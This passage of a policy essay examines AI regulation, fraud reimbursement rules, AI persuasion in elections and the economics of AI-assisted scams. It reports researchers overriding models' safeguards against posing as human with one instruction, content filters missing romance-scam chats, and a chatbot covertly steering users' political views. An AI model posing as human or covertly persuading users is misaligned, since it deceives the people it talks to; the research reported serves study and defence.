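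A provider needs only one such system however many products it sells, so the burden is heaviest for small firms. By these estimates, a start-up with one product and no existing procedures would pay between €202,000 and €344,500, excluding maintenance, which is more than the product is worth. A company with 50 high-risk products would pay between €12,860 and €21,100 per product. The start-up is close to the worst case, since many firms already have such procedures and the Act allows the smallest firms a simplified version. All these figures are forecasts because the duties do not apply yet.

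The Commission estimated that human oversight would also cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If lawmakers moved a writing assistant with 50,000 business customers into the high-risk tier, and each customer had to provide that oversight, the total cost to customers would be €250 million to €400 million a year.

Lost benefits are harder to see. Suppose people use Product B, the hypothetical mass-market service, a billion times a year, and each use is worth five cents to them. If a new duty keeps the product off the market for one month, they lose about €4 million, which is more than the €1 million of harm that the round of testing described earlier would have prevented.

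Uncertainty about the tier is another drawback. In 2023, before the AI Act was final, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify more than 100 AI systems. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) reports that the institute found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems to be high-risk. The 40 per cent is a poor guide to the position in 2026, because legislators settled the final filter after the study and the Commission's draft guidelines now resolve many doubtful cases.

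The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act still overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo says that the 2026 amendment mostly gave firms "more time to remain uncertain" about unfinished standards and overlapping assessments, and that this uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. Raposo still praises the ban on sexual deepfakes, a rule on tools, because it fixes a specific, demonstrable problem.

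Supporters of the downstream view can add that other laws already apply to many incidents, since almost half of those in the Commission's first review fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. But a law can apply to an incident and still do little for the victim. Britain's experience with payment fraud shows what an effective remedy requires.

### Making banks repay victims

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending money from their own accounts. Because the victims approve the payments, for years they had no general right to a refund. Many large British banks signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 per cent of what their customers lost. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17 per cent. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to repay eligible victims.

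The victim reports the fraud to their own bank, which usually has five business days to repay them. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not repay more than £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money then covers half the repayment. If a victim loses £2,100 and their bank deducts £100, the victim gets £2,000 and each bank pays £1,000. A bank can refuse to repay a customer who did not take enough care, unless the customer's vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves.

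The equal split gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Before the rule, that bank generally paid nothing when a fraudster used one of its accounts. Victims do not have to show that the fraudster used AI, or which model. A regulator would need that evidence to move a voice-cloning tool to a higher tier because of fraud.

Losses fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, in the first year compared with 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent, but it still ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, partly because firms record cases differently.

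It is hard to know how much of the fall the rule caused, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Frontier Economics therefore compared firms with different starting points. Among the five that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, that rate fell by 52 to 94 per cent. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by 23 per cent at most. The worst performers had the most to lose from the new liability, so one would expect this pattern if the rule worked. However, firms with unusually high rates in one period often have lower ones in the next for unrelated reasons. In interviews, many payment firms said the rule had prompted or accelerated their spending on prevention, which is some further evidence that it worked.

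The net benefit depends on how much fraud the rule merely displaced.

| Estimated effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in observed losses | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | 17 to 29 |
| Possible fall in scams that victims have not yet reported | 18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit with both adjustments | −4 to 8 |

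The rule does not cover payments to foreign accounts, and losses from scams involving such payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also does not cover, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began before the rule. Frontier Economics considers its estimate of the benefit conservative, because better AI tools and more online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

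Some critics predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers reckless or drive firms out of the market. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of either. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). But this is a weak test of whether refunds make people careless, because only 24 per cent of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew the rule existed.

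### What the EU's new rules add

EU law already requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a case in which a Polish woman selling something online entered her login details on a fake bank website, and a thief took about €700. On 15 October 2026 the court held that a bank must refund such a payment immediately, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can reclaim the money later if it proves the negligence.

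The new payment services rules extend this protection to some payments that customers approve themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, if a fraudster pretends to work for the customer's bank, the bank must refund the full amount, provided the customer informs the bank and the police. The bank has 15 business days to make the refund. The Council adopted the rules on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

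Online platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after someone reports it will also have to compensate banks for refunds. The British rule has no equivalent, although about 69 per cent of scams there start on online platforms, accounting for 30 per cent of the money lost. The British rule is broader in other respects. A British grandmother who sends money to a fake grandson can claim under it, whereas the EU's new refund right covers only scams in which the fraudster poses as the bank. Neither scheme requires the developer of the voice-cloning tool to pay.

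### Late remedies, small losses and lost elections

Law that responds to harm tends to arrive late. The Commission proposed the new payment rules in June 2023, so the legislative process alone has taken about three and a half years. Supporters of the downstream view reply that once such a rule exists, it can act before harm occurs, because a bank that expects to pay for the next scam will invest in stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of preparation resilience, and prefer it to relying on lawsuits, in which causation is often uncertain. But they concede in their follow-up that attackers can use a new AI capability immediately, and that governments have done too little to build resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

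Small losses are harder to address because few people would hire a lawyer over €20. Reimbursement can help by concentrating the losses at a few banks. Suppose the €20 scam with a million victims affects 20 banks equally, and half the victims claim, which is roughly the share of British victims who seek repayment. Each bank would lose €500,000, enough to justify an investigation. But the British rule would probably fail here, because a bank that deducts £100 from every claim pays nothing to the victim of a £20 scam and so has no loss of its own to prevent. This matters because the number of British scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly among lower-value scams.

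Harm to an election cannot be refunded like a financial loss. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after irregularities in an online campaign, but voters had to wait until May 2025 to vote again, and a court can rarely justify such a step. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect democracy beforehand, for instance by strengthening the free press, which is worth doing whatever effect AI turns out to have on votes. But when these defences fail, no institution has to cover the loss as a bank does, so nobody has the same incentive to improve them.

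Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar weakness in the case of social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, and the maker's reputation suffers. Harm is much harder to attribute to social media, and both market pressure and regulators have done too little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Downstream remedies are vaguest for the erosion of social trust and the decline of the free press, which they consider far more important than the catastrophic risks of AI.

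### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that officials watch the balance between attackers and defenders in each field, not just what attackers can do. For fraud, the strongest evidence against their view would be total losses that kept rising for years after banks strengthened their controls, counting scams that had moved elsewhere. They also want to track how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks, because regulators may not be able to intervene in time if adoption is too fast. In 2025 they had seen no such case. The number of people in the EU using ChatGPT's search function has more than quadrupled since then, though most searches are probably not the consequential tasks they had in mind.

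Evidence about particular tools could matter even more. Suppose investigators traced 60 per cent of cloned-voice scams to two services, and a consent check at those services prevented most of those scams. Calabresi's principle would support a duty on the two toolmakers, even if banks remained liable for the remaining scams. If the criminals switched to free models instead, the same principle would support putting liability back on the banks.

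## Does AI change elections once millions use it?

Supporters of the four views disagree about elections partly because they disagree about the facts. Those who favor user thresholds and cumulative assessment assume that chatbots and AI-made content can shift enough votes to matter. Defenders of the purpose test and of downstream remedies can reply that nobody has yet shown this in a real election. Both sides can cite good experiments, because the effect depends a lot on how people come to talk to the chatbot.

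### How a small effect could decide a result

Suppose a candidate wins by 100,000 votes. If 50,000 of the winner's voters had switched to the loser, the result would have been a tie, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A chatbot that moves a net 0.5 per cent of the voters it reaches would have to reach 10 million of them to do this:

people to reach = winning margin ÷ (2 × net share who switch) = 100,000 ÷ (2 × 0.005) = 10 million

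Five chatbots that each reach 2 million different voters would together have the same effect. Any one of them alone would switch only 10,000 votes and leave a margin of 80,000.

Persuasion in opposite directions cancels out. If a chatbot with 10 million users moves 1.5 per cent of them towards candidate A and 1 per cent towards candidate B, 250,000 people change their vote, but A's net gain is only 50,000. If the shares are 1.3 and 1.2 per cent, the same number change their vote, but A's net gain is only 10,000, and it would take 50 million users to reach the 50,000 that produces the tie. Different chatbots can also offset one another. If two of the five chatbots favour the other candidate, the five together switch a net 10,000 votes, the same as one alone.

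A very persuasive tool that both campaigns buy may affect an election less than a slight slant in one model that everybody uses, because the campaigns' uses of the tool can offset each other. An official would therefore need to know the direction of each product's influence as well as its strength.

### Experiments with open persuasion

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, describes two large experiments published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. For the *Science* paper, Kobi Hackenburg's team conducted more than 77,000 surveys in the United Kingdom and tested 19 language models on about 700 political issues. For the *Nature* paper, Hause Lin's team had more than 5,800 people talk with chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated an issue or a candidate from 0 to 100 before and after the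 conversation. The best models moved opinions on issues by roughly 10 points, but the effects on opinions of candidates were less consistent.

In the American part of the *Nature* study, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). A chatbot that favoured Donald Trump moved Harris supporters just over two points towards him, according to Brewminate. If both campaigns had reached the same number of opposing voters, most of the effect would have cancelled out.

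Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The human persuaders could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had time and money to prepare.

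| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI models won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's speed and message length, they made about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised their average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

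For an election, campaign advertising is a more relevant comparison than champion debaters, because few voters talk to one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so the number of users alone would be a poor measure of influence.

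### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in all these experiments talked about politics because the researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came much closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for trips, research and other ordinary tasks.

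After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, the third group also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

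| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on the policy | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that vote | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, although the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it do so. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen an argument, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the service.

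The arguments also had little effect on people who did see them, shifting their views by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make its arguments saw them more than twice as often but did not change their minds more. Covert influence may therefore grow with the number of people a chatbot reaches but not much with how often each person uses it.

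A one-point shift could still decide a close election. The chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. A company with a political aim would push everyone the same way, so it could win over only those who disagreed. If half of 10 million users disagreed and 1 per cent of them switched, the company would gain 50,000 votes, the same number as in the worked case. But the confidence interval for the one-point shift includes both zero and effects more than three times as large. Velez and colleagues have good evidence that covert persuasion is much weaker than the survey experiments suggest, but their sample was too small to show whether it could decide a close election.

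They expect smaller effects in a high-profile election, where people hold firmer views than on basic income. But they deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it. This gives a company some commercial reason not to deploy one. Auditors could catch a deliberate campaign by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing its answers, without knowing anything about its users.

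### Why a shift in a survey is not a shift in votes

Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat receiving and accepting as separate steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A survey experiment guarantees that participants receive the message.

In ordinary life the first step often fails. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, a service with 100 million such conversations a day would still receive about 10,000 requests for a recommendation.

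Other counts are higher. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that between 5 and 18 per cent of queries in his collections from Grok and ChatGPT were political. Most asked for facts rather than an opinion on whom to support. A Pew survey found that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In an electorate of 10 million, that would be 800,000 people, and a chatbot would have to switch a net 6.25 per cent of them to overturn a margin of 100,000. No experiment on candidates comes close to showing that ordinary answers have such an effect. A chatbot could reach more voters through conversations about taxes or immigration, as the covert one tried to do, but with much weaker arguments.

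The scales in the survey experiments also don't measure votes. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 has shifted by the average amount in the *Nature* study, but will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The same four points could change the vote of someone who rates the two candidates almost equally. Researchers therefore need to know which voters shifted, as well as the average shift.

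The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference in charitable donations had also disappeared. The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have less time to fade, and a chatbot can repeat its arguments, though nobody has tested whether repetition maintains the full effect.

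Another weakness of online surveys is that AI models can now pass as human respondents, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The five-to-ten-month follow-up is somewhat reassuring, because careless or fake answers are unlikely to produce a lasting difference between randomly assigned groups.

### The elections of 2024

About half the world's population lived in countries with national elections in 2024. The flood of deepfakes that many people expected that year did not come. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 US election, and that deceivers still relied mostly on misleading captions and staged images. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during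 major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half.

These counts are out of date because the tools are much better and campaigns are no longer reluctant to use them. They also covered only visible content, so they could not have detected a slight slant in private conversations.

Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round. The court's reasons mention undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. The judges did not identify an AI-made video or message that had changed votes, or estimate how many votes the irregularities had moved, though people cite this case more often than any other as proof of AI's influence.

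The intelligence files that the president declassified before the ruling mostly described older methods: some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, paid influencers, and a candidate who reported no campaign spending. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The case shows that coordinated online activity can lead a court to cancel an election, but AI's contribution remains unknown.

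It also shows that a small effect can decide who reaches a run-off. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the third-placed candidate from the second, who would have gone into the run-off. If a chatbot had switched a net 0.5 per cent of the voters it talked to from the second candidate to the third, it could have reversed their order by reaching fewer than 300,000 voters.

### The US midterms of 2026

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project identified political ads containing AI from disclaimers, news reports and visual signs (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By May it had found 33, with about $20 million behind them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million, and about 78 per cent of that money went to ads without a disclaimer. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*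 (2026) reports that the count reached 220 in October. These figures are minimums because nobody can recognise every use of AI in an ad.

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 per cent of the ads, so the two sides' AI ads are very unlikely to have cancelled each other out.

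The Republicans nevertheless lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Most of the $187 million also paid for airtime that campaigns would probably have bought anyway. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare an AI-made ad with the ordinary ad it replaced.

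The ads may also do harm that does not cancel out. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real footage. A fake from either party adds to that doubt. Chatbots are little help in spotting fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested chatbots in 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

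Simple factual errors by chatbots could also matter. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked answers from chatbots and Google's AI about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Most of these tools were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and they did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Eight per cent of American adults, or more than 20 million people, asked chatbots about the election. If each had asked one practical question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. Many would have found the right answer elsewhere, so the number of lost votes must be far lower. But someone who misses a deadline loses her vote whatever the margin, so no official has to prove that the election would have gone the other way to show harm.

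### Coordinated groups of AI accounts

Unlike a chatbot, an AI account on a social network doesn't need a user to start the conversation. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and 20 other researchers warned in *Science* about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal. Each account has a lasting identity and a memory. With little human supervision, the accounts can vary their language, respond to people and adjust based on which messages spread.

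The paper warns mainly about false consensus. People judge what is normal or popular partly by how many others seem to believe it. One operator with 10,000 accounts could make a fringe opinion look common in a local group or an online forum, even if every post was polite and legal. The paper calls for platforms to search continuously for unusual coordination and for independent observatories to share evidence of it.

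Others expected something similar at the midterms. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the sociologist Robb Willer says foreign or domestic groups could use AI agents to deepen divisions among Americans without much technical difficulty. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that campaigns no longer need psychological profiles of voters, because models can shape attitudes just by producing large amounts of plausible information.

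The known operations are much more modest than a swarm. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated articles in small and medium-sized news outlets, as Ahmed reports. The operatives deceived the outlets, but OpenAI's disclosure does not show that the articles changed any reader's vote.

Sceptics doubt that more content means more influence. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that misinformation was already abundant and cheap, and that it is limited by how many people want to read it. Hackenburg's team similarly argues that AI persuaders still have to get past identity checks and compete for attention, and that differences in exposure usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Platforms can also remove fake accounts in bulk once they find a connection between them.

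Velez and colleagues found few political conversations, but that is weaker evidence here because swarms would show their messages to people who never asked for them. Those messages would be short, though, and the experiments with the largest effects needed long conversations with attentive people. The warning about swarms is plausible as a forecast, and a successful swarm would indeed be hard to see. That is also a reason to be cautious about the forecast, because finding no swarms would fit it as well as finding some. Platforms could make the forecast easier to test by publishing regular estimates of how many political posts come from coordinated automated accounts and how many people see them.

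### An experiment large enough to answer the question

If AI changes an election result, that is a combination harm, whereas the harm from wrong answers about polling stations and deadlines adds up voter by voter. A regulator could measure those errors now by testing each product.

Measuring the effect on votes would require a much larger experiment than anyone has run on chatbots. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point in a close race, researchers would need about 157,000 voters in each of two groups. The main comparison by Velez and colleagues had 2,566 across all groups. Only the companies that run the most popular chatbots have enough users for such an experiment.

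One precedent is a message that Facebook showed to about 60 million users on the day of the 2010 US midterms. It encouraged them to vote and included pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues used public voting records to compare these users with a randomly chosen group that saw no message. They estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly, or one in 1,000 of those who saw it, and another 280,000 through their friends. A survey of ordinary size would not have detected such a small effect.

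Chatbot companies could run an experiment that randomises a safeguard, since it would be wrong to feed propaganda to randomly chosen voters in a real election. In randomly chosen towns, all the large chatbots would follow stricter rules on political neutrality for the last two months of a campaign, while in other towns they would behave as usual. Researchers would then compare the towns' official results, because individual ballots are secret. They would need even more people than the 157,000 per group, because neighbours tend to vote alike. If the companies all used the same towns, the comparison would capture their combined effect, which no company can measure alone.

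A difference of half a point in the same direction across many towns would be strong evidence for treating widely used chatbots as a risk to elections, including those that Annex III leaves out because they influence votes only as a by-product. If the plausible range for the effect were narrow and close to zero, officials could keep chatbots in their current tier and concentrate on wrong answers and fake accounts. The experiment would miss any effect that the safeguard didn't remove, so a company could not prove itself harmless by testing a weak safeguard. From January 2027, when ChatGPT's extra duties under the Digital Services Act begin, approved researchers should be able to request some of the necessary data on it, but they would still need a randomly chosen comparison group.

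## Does cheap AI raise the total of fraud?

Fraud is a clearer case of aggregate harm than elections, because fraud losses add up, while votes pushed in opposite directions cancel out. Officials can also measure fraud losses in pounds or dollars. It is much harder to tell how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI.

### What an attempt is worth

On average, an attempt pays if:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

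Suppose one fraud attempt in 20,000 succeeds and brings in €1,000, so an attempt is worth €0.05 on average. If a person has to write the messages at €0.20 each, ten million attempts cost €2 million and bring in €500,000, so nobody makes them. If AI cuts the cost to €0.01 each, the same attempts cost €100,000 and make a profit of €400,000. Five hundred people then lose €1,000 each, even though the messages are no more convincing than before.

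In practice, fraudsters choose their targets. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, modelled this choice at Microsoft Research. A few people are viable targets, meaning that an attack on them would pay, and the fraudster can only guess who they are. How selective he should be depends on this ratio:

(non-viable people ÷ viable people) × (cost of an attempt ÷ net gain from a success)

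In Herley's example, the fraudster can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. If the ratio is 1,000, he makes the most money by attacking only the likeliest targets, and he reaches 0.19 per cent of the viable people. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, the ratio would fall to 100 and he would reach 5.18 per cent, about 27 times as many victims. By the same reasoning, some fraud pays even at €0.20 an attempt if criminals can pick out the likeliest victims, and cheaper attempts make it profitable to target less likely victims too.

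Herley's model also explains why so many scam emails told absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes. Sending the email cost almost nothing, but each reply led to a long conversation, and with a plausible story most people who replied would have dropped out before paying. An absurd story put off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the fraudster spent his time on people likely to pay. If a chatbot can hold the conversation for a few cents, he no longer needs to screen people this way. He can tell a plausible story and have the chatbot talk to everyone who replies, including people who are more skeptical.

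A fraudster still has to pay to get the money out, often by recruiting people who let him use their bank accounts. If that costs €600 per successful fraud, an attempt in the first example is worth €0.02 and is still profitable, since it costs €0.01. If it costs €850, an attempt is worth only €0.0075 and loses money even with the chatbot.

### Scam compounds and chatbots

Romance-baiting depends heavily on conversation. The fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run such scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff only contacted victims and built their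 trust. A few senior operators then took over to extract the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. That may soon change, since a given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper and police raids make compounds more expensive to run.

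The researchers also tested whether AI could do the workers' job. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent, built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that made typing errors and paused before answering. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (about 46 per cent) did so for the AI agent and four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also said they trusted the AI agent more, and they sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages.

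This experiment is small, and installing a free app is very different from handing over one's savings. The two partners recommended different apps, and the humans had six hours of training, whereas a worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may be beaten for missing a quota. But an AI agent doesn't need to outperform a skilled fraudster to increase fraud, because if it does about as well for less money, more attempts will be profitable.

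In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted who clicked on a link. Personalised emails that AI researched and wrote by itself got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while a generic message got 12 per cent. A click does not mean that the recipient lost money, but AI removes the need for an expert to research each target by hand.

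Safeguards did little to prevent the romance scam. Gressel and colleagues used a single instruction to override the models' safeguards against posing as human, and three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. As with phishing emails, each message looks innocent on its own, and the request for money may come weeks later on a different app.

AI companies' own reports confirm that criminals use their products. In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that offered several AI models, including Claude, to people running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. Such reports show that a criminal market exists, but they can't be used to calculate total fraud, because each company sees only its own accounts and chooses which cases to publish. Companies also seldom learn whether a victim paid, and nobody monitors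 the free models that criminals run on their own computers.

### What the official totals record

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed official figures on AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it published a count of complaints related to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

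| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
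| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a money transfer. The romance category includes calls from someone pretending to be a relative in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to those calls, a tiny part of the total.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and nobody has to examine the message or recording. The count therefore misses every victim who never suspected AI, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. The count can also be too high, because a complaint about a fake company that promised profits from AI trading would seem to meet the definition even if a person wrote the whole pitch.

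The true share of losses in which criminals used AI is probably much larger than 4.3 per cent. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If those groups all used ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 insiders did, AI played some part in about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. But the groups were already stealing billions when their workers copied and pasted from scripts, so most of those losses can't be attributed to AI.

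Other official sources are less helpful on this point. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the association of British banks and payment firms, sorts approved payments to fraudsters by type of scam, payment method, banking channel, and whether the scam began online, by telephone or by email. None of these categories identifies AI. Europol, the EU's police agency, has warned that AI makes online fraud cheaper and more convincing, but its threat assessments describe methods and do not total the losses from AI. The British consumer group Which? blamed "AI-driven scams" for part of the 2025 increase in payment fraud, but the British figures do not show whether that is right.

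### Losses before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so losses up to that year owe almost nothing to chatbots.

| Year | US losses reported to the FBI | UK payment fraud losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | £1,205 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | £1,314 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | £1,212 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | £1,168 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | £1,228 million |
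| 2025 | $20.9 billion | £1,280 million |

American fraud losses grew by about 57 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. British losses in 2025 were still below their 2021 level. If chatbots had transformed fraud as soon as they appeared, losses should have grown faster.

These figures don't prove that AI had no effect. The early growth had other causes. Complaints jumped during the pandemic, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*, and cryptocurrency gave criminals a fast way to receive money from abroad. Without AI, growth might have slowed further after 2022. But anyone who credits AI with the whole $10.6 billion increase since 2022 has to explain why losses rose faster before then.

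The size of individual losses may be more revealing than the total. If AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, criminals will probably pursue targets that were not worth the effort before, so the number of victims should grow faster than the losses. British card fraud fits this pattern, with cases rising by 11 per cent in 2025 while losses hardly changed, but AI may not be the cause. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and UK Finance attributes the fall to extra security checks, such as one-time passcodes. Criminals now trick people into revealing the codes, but they get less from each card.

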